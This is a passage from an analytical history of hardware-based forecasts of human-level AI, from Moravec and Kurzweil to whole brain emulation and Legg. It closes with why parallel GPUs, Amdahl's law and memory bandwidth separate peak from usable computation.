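At the pace Moravec reported for the late 1990s, the date would have been about 2016. A date in the 2020s requires a doubling time of between 15 and 22 months, so his forecast allows for some slowdown, even though he saw signs of further acceleration in his chart. The starting point is also generous. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of the matching chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that personal computers costing a few thousand dollars had passed 100 MIPS in 1997. If $1,000 bought only 100 MIPS in 1998, the three dates in the middle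 row become 2018, 2028 and 2038.

Moravec knew that engineers doubted the trend would last. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, many of them had warned that it would soon end, but progress then sped up. Similar warnings came in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres and a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars. He thought existing methods could last another decade and yield chips of over 100,000 MIPS. Beyond that he counted on components that existed only in laboratories, such as single-electron transistors, which use the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they shrink. Laboratories had mostly run them at a few degrees above absolute zero. A chip of 100,000 MIPS has a thousandth of the target performance, so existing methods would cover fewer than eight of the 17.6 doublings.

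### Does hardware set the pace of AI?

Moravec expected machine intelligence to arrive soon after the hardware. He based this on the decades AI programs had spent running at about 1 MIPS. By his account, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets fell as quickly as prices did. AI groups used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could do 1 MIPS, and AI groups had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to each program then doubled about once a year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

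He matched these speeds with what robot-vision programs could do:

| Speed | Task in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex grey patch, as a guided missile does |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Perceive surroundings coarsely in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Nobody had yet run the last task in real time, so Moravec inferred the speed it required from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS. Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-defined features, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

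These cases show that slow hardware can make a program impractical. EQP would have needed almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine, and few researchers would have left it running that long. But the cases don't show that hardware determined the rate of progress, because other things improved in the same years. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech-recognition program, needed hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers as well as a fast machine.

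Chess is the closest thing to a comparison group. Computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess avoided the long stagnation at 1 MIPS, and its programs improved steadily from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. This fits Moravec's argument well, but chess also has exact rules and attracted talented machine designers. Moravec himself credited a handful of good ideas and a store of analysed openings and endings, along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined.

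Hanson objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought processing power limited those fields. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Examples from chess, vision and speech can't show that faster computers would have helped with those other problems. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only conscious thought, since most intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not quite answer, but said that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases and that computer power was currently the pacing factor.

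Hanson also asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest one that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that nobody had more than 1 MIPS, but some laboratories had owned a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. In 1992 Moravec himself tried half a dozen ways to run a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, but the processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Some researchers therefore had much more computing power on paper than they could use for work like his.

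Moravec used a small model to examine whether dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would help. The model starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, and assumes that the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If a funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14, but ten people probably can't make all the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec thought AI needed a great deal of trial and error, which required many people.

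That reply amounts to conceding a good part of Hanson's case, because the date in the model now depends on the number of researchers as well as on the hardware. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked the essential part, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of people and MIPS produce. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

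Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, called speed just one necessary condition for machine intelligence. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project, a large AI programme of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but little came of it. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, yet nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, and AI researchers had been working with machines a hundred million times too weak.

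### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the low end of a range. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he set out a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of the twenty-first century.

For the top of his range, Bostrom assumed that a computer has to simulate every neuron separately. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he rounded to 10^17 and treated as operations. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher and might be far lower, because many neurons often fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise. The bottom of the range, Moravec's 10^14, is based on the assumption that a program can replace whole blocks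 of a thousand neurons.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 in 2004 if speeds doubled every 12 months and in 2008 if they doubled every 18. For his upper estimate he gave 2015 and 2024, which match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. The supercomputer was 3,000 times faster than Moravec's 500-MIPS machine, a lead of 11.6 doublings, or about 12 to 17 years, so the two could use the same estimate of the brain and still publish dates more than a decade apart.

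Another reason the dates at the top of the range are less secure than those at the bottom is that Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Both of his upper dates fall after that, when a forecaster could only ask which machines were physically possible.

Bostrom saw a problem with the earlier dates. To run a mind on 10^14 operations per second, programmers must know how to replace a thousand neurons with something simpler. If they can learn this only by first building a complete artificial brain neuron by neuron, the simpler version will come after human-level AI. The first human-level AI would then need hardware near the top of the range.

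Bostrom also estimated when the software might be possible. Programmers would not have to write an intelligent program by hand if they could copy the brain's learning rules and initial structure, then let the machine learn as a child does, through cameras, microphones and conversation. He supposed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that neuroscientists might know enough about them, and about the initial structure, by 2012. He called this "a wild guess". The main risk to this approach was that the brain might depend on a huge amount of inherited wiring, but Bostrom thought this unlikely because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region in newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.

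Bostrom was right to favor networks that learn over systems that people fill with facts by hand. But he underestimated backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors. He thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, yet engineers later used it to train language models with billions of parameters, without knowing the brain's own learning rules.

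In an October 2005 postscript to the paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, so the world's fastest computer had passed Moravec's figure within the predicted years. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, but this didn't contradict his forecast, since he had allowed AI researchers up to ten more years to get access to such a machine. The same postscript describes Blue Brain, a project to simulate 10,000 neurons in great biological detail on a computer of 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a hundred times his old upper figure. In March 2008 he added that he had meant only to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by then at less than 50%.

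## 1999 to 2011: Kurzweil's accelerating curve and the tables for brain emulation

Moravec's price chart curved upwards, but he extrapolated from it at a steady rate. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built speech-recognition systems and reading machines for the blind, assumed in his forecast that growth would keep accelerating. His estimate of the computing power needed for machine intelligence was 200 times Moravec's, but he still expected a $1,000 machine to supply it by about 2020.

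### A requirement of 2 × 10^16

Kurzweil assumed that most of the brain's computing happens in the connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection:

**10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second**

He had used the same figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he considered it rather high. It is a fifth of Bostrom's upper estimate, mainly because Bostrom gave each neuron five times as many connections. Like Bostrom, Kurzweil thought such differences would move the date by only a few years.

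Kurzweil's 1999 book gives two prices for a computer that matches the brain. Its timeline for 2019 lists one at $4,000, in 1999 dollars, but elsewhere he expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain "by around the year 2020". If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a machine that costs $4,000 in 2019 will cost $1,000 in 2021, so the two passages roughly agree. The 2001 essay also gives two dates for matching the brain, 2023 in a list and "around 2020" in the text.

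In 2005, the year of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil halved his estimate of the computation required. In a Forbes article excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he wrote that 10^16 calculations per second would provide a functional equivalent of every region of the brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that by around 2020, this time based on the semiconductor industry's projections. Halving the requirement brings the date forward by only one doubling time, or about a year.

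Kurzweil also brought the date forward by assuming that computers after 2000 would mostly do the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. He estimated that this saved about six years, so his date of 2023 would become about 2029 on ordinary processors. It is hard to tell how much of this discount his published formula includes. The formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, which is far less than 100 times what Moravec's figures imply for an ordinary computer of that year.

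### A doubling time that shrinks

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 bought. From 1910 to 1950, price-performance took three years to double. The doubling time then fell to two years until 1966, and by 2001 it was down to one. He fitted this formula:

**calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

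In Kurzweil's curve, the exponent's yearly rise grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, whereas in an ordinary exponential trend it stays constant. The doubling time therefore shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023.

Extrapolating from the formula's value for 2000 at different rates shows how much this matters. From that value, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double 22.9 times to match one human brain and 56.1 times to match ten billion brains, Kurzweil's figure for the whole human race.

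| Doubling time after 2000 | One brain for $1,000 | Ten billion brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as in Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Fixed at 1.2 years | 2027 | 2067 |
| Fixed at 18 months | 2034 | 2084 |
| Fixed at 24 months | 2045 | 2112 |

The acceleration brings the $1,000 brain forward by only about four years. Most of Kurzweil's early date comes from the fast doubling he started with, and a forecaster who used a doubling time of 24 months instead would predict a date 22 years later. The acceleration matters far more over longer periods. It brings the date in the last column forward by 18 years, and a forecaster in 1950 who extended that year's doubling time of 2.2 years would have predicted the $1,000 brain for about 2070.

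Kurzweil explained the acceleration with a small model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computers help to produce that knowledge, so W grows at a rate proportional to V. These two assumptions make V grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, he added spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, and made W grow at a rate proportional to N × V.

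The model is sensitive to both of its assumptions. If spending levels off, the doubling time stops shrinking. If knowledge has diminishing returns, so that V grows only as the square root of W, then at constant spending V grows linearly rather than exponentially. Kurzweil regarded his assumption that V is proportional to W as conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. But he didn't measure W separately, so we can't tell from a good fit to the price data whether that assumption is right.

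The price data fit a smooth acceleration less well than Kurzweil thought. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, fitted separate curves to different twenty-year stretches of computer prices. The time for a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar was roughly 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s. They suggested that cheap home computers with weak processors had held the average down. The last rate is close to Kurzweil's one doubling a year, so he had the current pace about right. However, a trend that slowed for two decades and then recovered gives little reason to expect further acceleration. For Kurzweil's own 1999 data, Sandberg and Bostrom reported a single growth rate of tenfold every 6.7 years, or a doubling every two years, which is the last row of the table.

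Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because chips could not shrink forever. He thought each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the next one takes over. He counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and thought a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry could be a million times more powerful than the brain.

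Four earlier shifts from one computing technology to another are some evidence that a fifth will come, but they don't show when. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he later maintained that they were. John Rennie disagreed in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). He called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the chip market, by 2015.

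Kurzweil also claimed that accelerating returns apply to all technology. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of choosing examples that fit, and readers who commented on it listed some that don't, such as the speed record for crewed aircraft, which had stood since 1976. These counterexamples weaken the general law more than the hardware forecast, which depends only on the price of computing continuing to fall. They matter more for his claim that software would keep up with hardware, because that claim relied on exponential growth in another field, neuroscience.

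### 2020, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil called hardware with the power of a brain necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, about nine years after he expected a $1,000 machine to have that power. He defined it by the Turing test, as Turing's imitation game is now known, and bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029.

The Singularity is later still. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045:

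- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
- The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines. A year's production will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. A year's production will then be a billion times more powerful than all human brains.

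Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the last step because he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts saw no reason why a billionfold surplus would transform the world if producing enough hardware to match all of humanity every year would not. Choosing the later threshold made his forecast date more than a decade later. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compared a year's production of hardware with the total stock of brains, though this error is smaller if machines last only a few years.

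The growth rates in this argument are also odd. If $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 and 10^17 in the early 2030s, price-performance doubles only every three or four years. It then has to rise a billionfold by the mid-2040s, doubling about every five months. Kurzweil may have chosen 10^17 to be cautious, but then the three figures do not lie on one curve. The formula from his 2001 essay also reaches 10^26 for $1,000 only in the late 2040s.

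In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI. In 2005 he defined the Singularity as a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. The newer book describes it as a merger in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power they were born with. Under that definition, the date of the Singularity depends on medicine and nanotechnology as well as the price of computers.

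### Software from brain scans

Kurzweil expected the software within a decade of the hardware because he thought neuroscience was also growing exponentially. He claimed that the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, as was the size of the databases of scans and models. Researchers were quickly turning new data into working models, and by 2005 they had simulations of a few dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. He concluded that effective models of most of the brain would exist within two decades, and that engineers could then extract the brain's principles of operation and run them on the new hardware.

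The doubtful step in Kurzweil's argument is from data to understanding. A scanner with twice the resolution produces more data, but nobody has a unit for understanding, so nobody can say that understanding doubles. AI Impacts similarly complained that Kurzweil showed software will develop fast in some sense, but never expressed that speed in years or compared it with the speed of hardware progress. It named Allen as a critic who had disputed the rate of progress, and thought that settling the dispute would take better measures of neuroscience and a clearer idea of its relevance to AI. According to Rennie, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected more bluntly that nobody had "more than the faintest idea" how to build such a machine.

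According to a reader of the review, Kurzweil also argued that the human genome contains the instructions for building a brain, so the shortest program that behaves like a brain shouldn't be much longer than the compressed genome. The reader agreed but saw that little follows from this, because a short program can still be very hard to find and can need any amount of computing to run. The genome also builds only a newborn brain, which then needs years of experience in a suitable environment.

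The critics had a good case against Kurzweil's view that the software would come from brain scanning. Their case that it would arrive later than he predicted was weaker, because the software could come from another source, as it later did with backpropagation.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom examined whole brain emulation, a way to get the software with much less understanding. It means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave as the original would. Their report, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007, distinguishes knowing how the brain's parts respond to each other from knowing why their arrangement produces intelligence. Emulation needs the first kind of knowledge and very little of the second, so in principle scientists could run a working copy of a brain without understanding how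 it thinks.

Emulating a brain without a theory of how it works takes a much larger computer, because an engineer who doesn't know which details matter has to include all those that might. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan therefore depends on an assumption they call scale separation, that below some level of detail the small parts affect the large ones only on average. This is true of a laser, whose light physicists can predict without tracking each atom, but not of a turbulent fluid. If the brain is like the fluid, emulation is infeasible at any practical level of detail.

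*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) lists eleven possible levels of detail for simulating a brain, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. The computing requirement at each level is the number of things the program tracks, multiplied by the operations each one takes per time step and the number of time steps per second. All three tend to rise with the level of detail. At the level of electrophysiology, the program divides the neurons into 10^15 small compartments and follows the currents and voltages in each. With 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps a second, this requires 10^22 FLOP/s.

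A simpler model, in which neurons only fire and affect each other through synapses, needs 10^18 according to their table, though the entries in that row (10^15 connections, ten operations and 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19. A more detailed model that also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments needs 10^25. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 is below all three.

Sandberg and Bostrom then calculated when $1 million would buy each machine, using two price trends. FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold about every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

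| What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Currents and voltages in each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
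| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

The last column corrects an apparent mistake in the published supercomputer dates. The commodity dates follow from the report's formula and a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer dates fit only a budget of about $100 million. The first, 2008, refers to Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached 10^15 FLOP/s that year and cost roughly $100 million. With the budget stated in the table, the supercomputer dates should be seven or eight years later.

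That correction is small compared with the differences between rows. Within a row, a tenfold error in the requirement adds only about five years, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact numbers were unnecessary. But their workshop participants mostly placed the necessary level somewhere between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them, and the computing requirements of those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, a difference of 45 years on the commodity trend. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes, which would push the commodity date past 2100.

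Memory was less of an obstacle. The model of firing neurons needs about 8,000 terabytes and the electrical model about 10,000, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected that much memory to cost $1 million by 2019.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concluded that if the electrical level is enough, human brain emulations should be possible before the middle of the century. The supercomputer trend supports this even after the correction, giving a date of 2041. On the commodity trend, $1 million would not buy the machine until 2068, but $1 billion would buy it in 2049. The report also cites a study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main limit for large parallel machines and their performance to level off between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. The lower end is enough to model the firing of neurons, but the electrical model needs 10^22 FLOP/s, ten times the upper end. Any date for the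 electrical model therefore assumes a technology that did not yet exist.

A footnote in the report mentions a debate at the time over whether consumer graphics cards should count as costing only $0.20 per billion FLOP/s. That is about 1/2,000 of the commodity price the report used, and it would bring every date in the commodity column forward by about 21 years if a brain model could make full use of such a card.

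### A researcher's own date

Kurzweil, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about AI largely from outside AI laboratories. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a forecast on his blog and reviewed it every year. His post for 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, starts with computing power and a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that Legg expected machines with 10^18 FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020 and human-level AI to arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

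In Legg's prediction of "2025 to 2028", the two dates are the most likely year and the average of a skewed (log-normal) distribution, rather than the ends of a range. He described it this way at the end of 2011, when he left the prediction unchanged. The average is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Its midpoint, the year by which he thought the chance was even, is about 2027. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve a range of simple problems.

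Legg argued that better hardware makes it easier to find the right software. Researchers with more computing power can search a larger space of possible programs. They can also accept a less efficient program, and there are more inefficient programs that work than efficient ones. This is a better argument than an appeal to the brain's speed, because it explains how a faster machine would help someone who doesn't yet know what to run on it.

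How much faster hardware helps depends on the kind of search. If researchers tried every program in turn, each extra binary digit in the program's length would double the number to try, so a computer a million times faster could search programs only 20 digits longer in the same time. The benefit is much larger if the researcher or the learning algorithm can use the result of each attempt to choose the next, because faster hardware then speeds up a search that is already making progress. The forecaster still has to judge how good that search is.

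Legg considered neuroscience as well as hardware, and wrote in the same post that a year of exposure to the field had helped to clarify his thinking. He did not treat an early date as good news. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported on a talk Legg gave that October to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, which ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

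Legg's date has hardly moved since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports an interview in which he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. But he may have meant something more demanding by "human-level" in 2009, in which case his forecast has slipped by a few years.

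### If the software comes last

Legg and Kurzweil both predicted that machine intelligence would arrive five to nine years after the hardware for it. Many of their critics thought the software would take much longer and found this reassuring. But Shulman and Sandberg argued in their 2010 paper on a software-limited singularity that a longer delay would make the change more sudden, because more hardware would be available when the software finally worked. Sandberg summarized this conclusion in the title of his blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*.

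Kurzweil expected the world to spend $10^12 a year on computing in 2030. At that level of spending, if the first human-level program appears when the hardware for one copy costs $100 million, a year's production of computers could run 10,000 copies. The owners would have to choose carefully what to use them for, and most people would notice little at first. If the program appears when the hardware for one copy costs $1,000, a year's production could run a billion copies. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the second case comes 25 years after the first.

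The copies would not need to be taught separately. Kurzweil had pointed out that a machine can share what it has learned with billions of others, whereas a person who learns French can't transfer the skill to anyone else. With a thousand times the hardware one mind requires, the owners could run a thousand minds at human speed or, if the program divides well among processors, one mind much faster. Either way, they could have the machines work on improving AI. When hardware is scarce, the next step has to wait for new chips and the factories that make them, but an improvement in software can spread to existing machines as fast as people can copy it.

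The size of the surplus follows from the argument only if the program is about as efficient as the brain. Bostrom had expected early programs to be wasteful, and Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point about emulation, where the first version may include detail that later ones can leave out. If the first program needs 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^16, the same hardware can run only a millionth as many copies. The jump would then come later, when somebody finds a more efficient version, and it could still be sudden.

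Legg's reasoning counts against a very long lag. If more computing power makes the software easier to find, a growing surplus of hardware raises the chance that somebody finds it, which tends to keep the surplus from growing very large. A long delay followed by an abrupt change would require a missing piece that faster computers do little to supply, such as a theoretical insight.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the opposite order for brain emulation, with computing power and the money for large scanning facilities most likely to hold it back. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be expensive and few, and their number will grow only as fast as prices fall. If scanning comes last, hardware will have become cheaper in the meantime, so the first successful scan could run on many machines at once.

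## From 2005: parallel chips and the gap between peak and useful computation

The forecasts of Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil extended a trend in which new computers usually ran old programs faster, even if the programs were unchanged. This mostly stopped around 2005, when manufacturers began to put more processors on each chip instead of making each processor faster. Operations per dollar kept rising, but a program could use the extra operations only if programmers could divide its work into parts that run at the same time and memory could deliver the data fast enough.

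### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, engineers made chips faster by shrinking transistors. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains this with a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of 1.4:

- About twice as many transistors (1.4²) fit on the same area.
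- Each transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock rate can rise by the same factor.
- Each switch takes only 1/1.4³ of the energy, or about 36%.

The heat per unit of area is the number of transistors in that area times how often each switches times the energy per switch, or 1.4² × 1.4 ÷ 1.4³ = 1. So the chip does 2.7 times as much switching without getting hotter.

The rule depends on lowering the voltage, because the energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. By 2004 engineers could no longer lower the voltage at the old pace, partly because small transistors leak current. At a fixed voltage, the same step reduces the energy per switch only by a factor of 1.4 and doubles the heat per unit area. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a chip, and the fastest processors were already near that limit.

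Intel's chips reached 2 GHz (two billion cycles per second) in August 2001. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an article for programmers, Sutter (2004) pointed out that Intel would have had a 10 GHz chip by early 2005 if the earlier trend had continued. Intel had instead reached 3.4 GHz and had just abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip.

According to the National Research Council, processor performance, measured by clock rate, grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, doubling every 18 months, and about twofold per decade afterwards. A hundred-thousandfold gain takes 25 years at the earlier rate and 166 years at the later rate. The hardware forecasts therefore held only because manufacturers could add processors.

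They could do so because the number of transistors per chip was still growing exponentially. Slower processors also use less energy per operation. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and a lower clock rate usually allows a lower voltage. If both fall by 20%, power falls by about half (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such processors produce about as much heat as the original and can do 1.6 times as many operations per second.

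Sutter warned that two 3 GHz processors do not match one 6 GHz processor. They spend time keeping their copies of the data consistent, and a program written as a single sequence of steps can use only one of them. Sutter and Larus (2005) added that existing programs might run slightly slower on the new chips, whose individual processors were simpler and had lower clock rates. The National Research Council found that by 2011 programmers were making good use of two or four processors by giving each a separate task, but had mostly not managed to divide a single task among several processors.

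Graphics was an exception. A picture has millions of points, and a program can compute most of them independently, so a graphics processor (GPU) can use hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units at once. Neural networks later suited the same design because their computation consists mostly of multiplications that don't depend on each other.

### What a peak figure counts

For a parallel chip, manufacturers calculate peak performance with this formula:

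**peak performance = arithmetic units × clock rate × operations per unit per cycle**

Nvidia's specification for the GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer GPU that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, lists 21,760 units and a top clock rate of 2.41 GHz. In each cycle, a unit can do one fused multiply-add, a multiplication followed by an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations. The peak is therefore 21,760 × 2.41 × 10^9 × 2, or 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s. (As *Transformative AI and Compute* notes, some people count a multiply-add as one operation, which puts their estimates off by a factor of two.)

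Whether a gaming card has reached Moravec's threshold of 10^14 instructions per second therefore depends heavily on how much of the card's peak speed a program can use.

The same question came up in May 2005, when Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) announced that the PlayStation 3 would have "an overwhelming computing power of 2 teraflops", or 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Of this, 218 billion FLOP/s came from the main processor, the Cell, and 1.8 trillion from the graphics chip.

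The Cell's share, 218 billion FLOP/s, is plausible as a peak. At 3.2 GHz, it equals 68 operations per cycle. Seven small cores, each able to multiply and add four 32-bit numbers at once, account for 56 of them. In February, Sony Computer Entertainment and its partners described a Cell with eight such cores and clock speeds above 4 GHz. The console's version kept the eighth core as a spare, so a chip with one faulty core was still usable.

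The graphics chip's share is much harder to accept, because at 550 MHz the chip would need to do almost 3,300 operations per cycle. A commonly quoted later figure for the same chip is 230 billion FLOP/s, about an eighth of Sony's. The difference probably comes from circuits that could do only one fixed step in drawing a picture, such as filtering a surface's texture.

In 2006, at Sony's figure of 2 × 10^12 operations per second per console, five consoles would have reached Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain. They would have cost about $2,500 at the launch price of the cheaper model. With the lower figure for the graphics chip, it would have taken about 22 consoles and $11,000. Both estimates assume a program that keeps every unit in every console busy.

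### Work that cannot be divided

Some steps of a program need the result of the step before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit what parallel hardware can achieve. If *s* is the share of the running time that a program spends on serial steps when it runs on one unit, and *N* is the number of units, then:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

| Serial share | Speed-up with 16 units | With 1,000 units | With 21,760 units | With unlimited units |
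|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 13.9 | 91 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 16.0 | 909 | 6,852 | 10,000 |

If 1% of a program's work is serial, the 21,760 units of an RTX 5090 run it less than 100 times as fast as one unit would, which is less than 0.5% of the peak. Reaching even half of the peak requires a serial share below about one part in 22,000.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with a larger machine usually give it a larger problem, in which the serial steps take up a smaller share. AI developers have likewise used faster hardware to train larger networks instead of training the old ones in less time. Some serial work remains, since a language model can't produce the hundredth word of an answer before the ninety-ninth. The parallel work is in the billions of multiplications that produce each word.

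Amdahl's law probably matters less for a program that imitates the brain than for an ordinary one. Neurons work simultaneously, and the brain recognises an image in very few serial steps, since Merkle's limit is about a hundred synapses in sequence. But the brain has a great many connections, and imitating them requires a lot of memory and communication.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline

An arithmetic unit can't work without data. Sutter estimated that in 2004 a processor often took 10 to 50 times as long to get data from main memory as from its cache, a small memory on the chip itself. Later chips widened the imbalance. *Transformative AI and Compute* calls the result a processing overhang, in which hardware can process data faster than its memory and connections can supply it.

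How much this matters depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte fetched. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson turned this into a simple rule in 2009, which they named the roofline:

**attainable speed = the smaller of peak performance and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity**

The RTX 4090, the predecessor of the RTX 5090, has a peak performance of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and can read about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. When it runs a language model for one user, with each parameter stored as a 16-bit number, it reads every parameter once per token and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. Each parameter occupies two bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is one operation per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the card to about 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1.2% of its peak.

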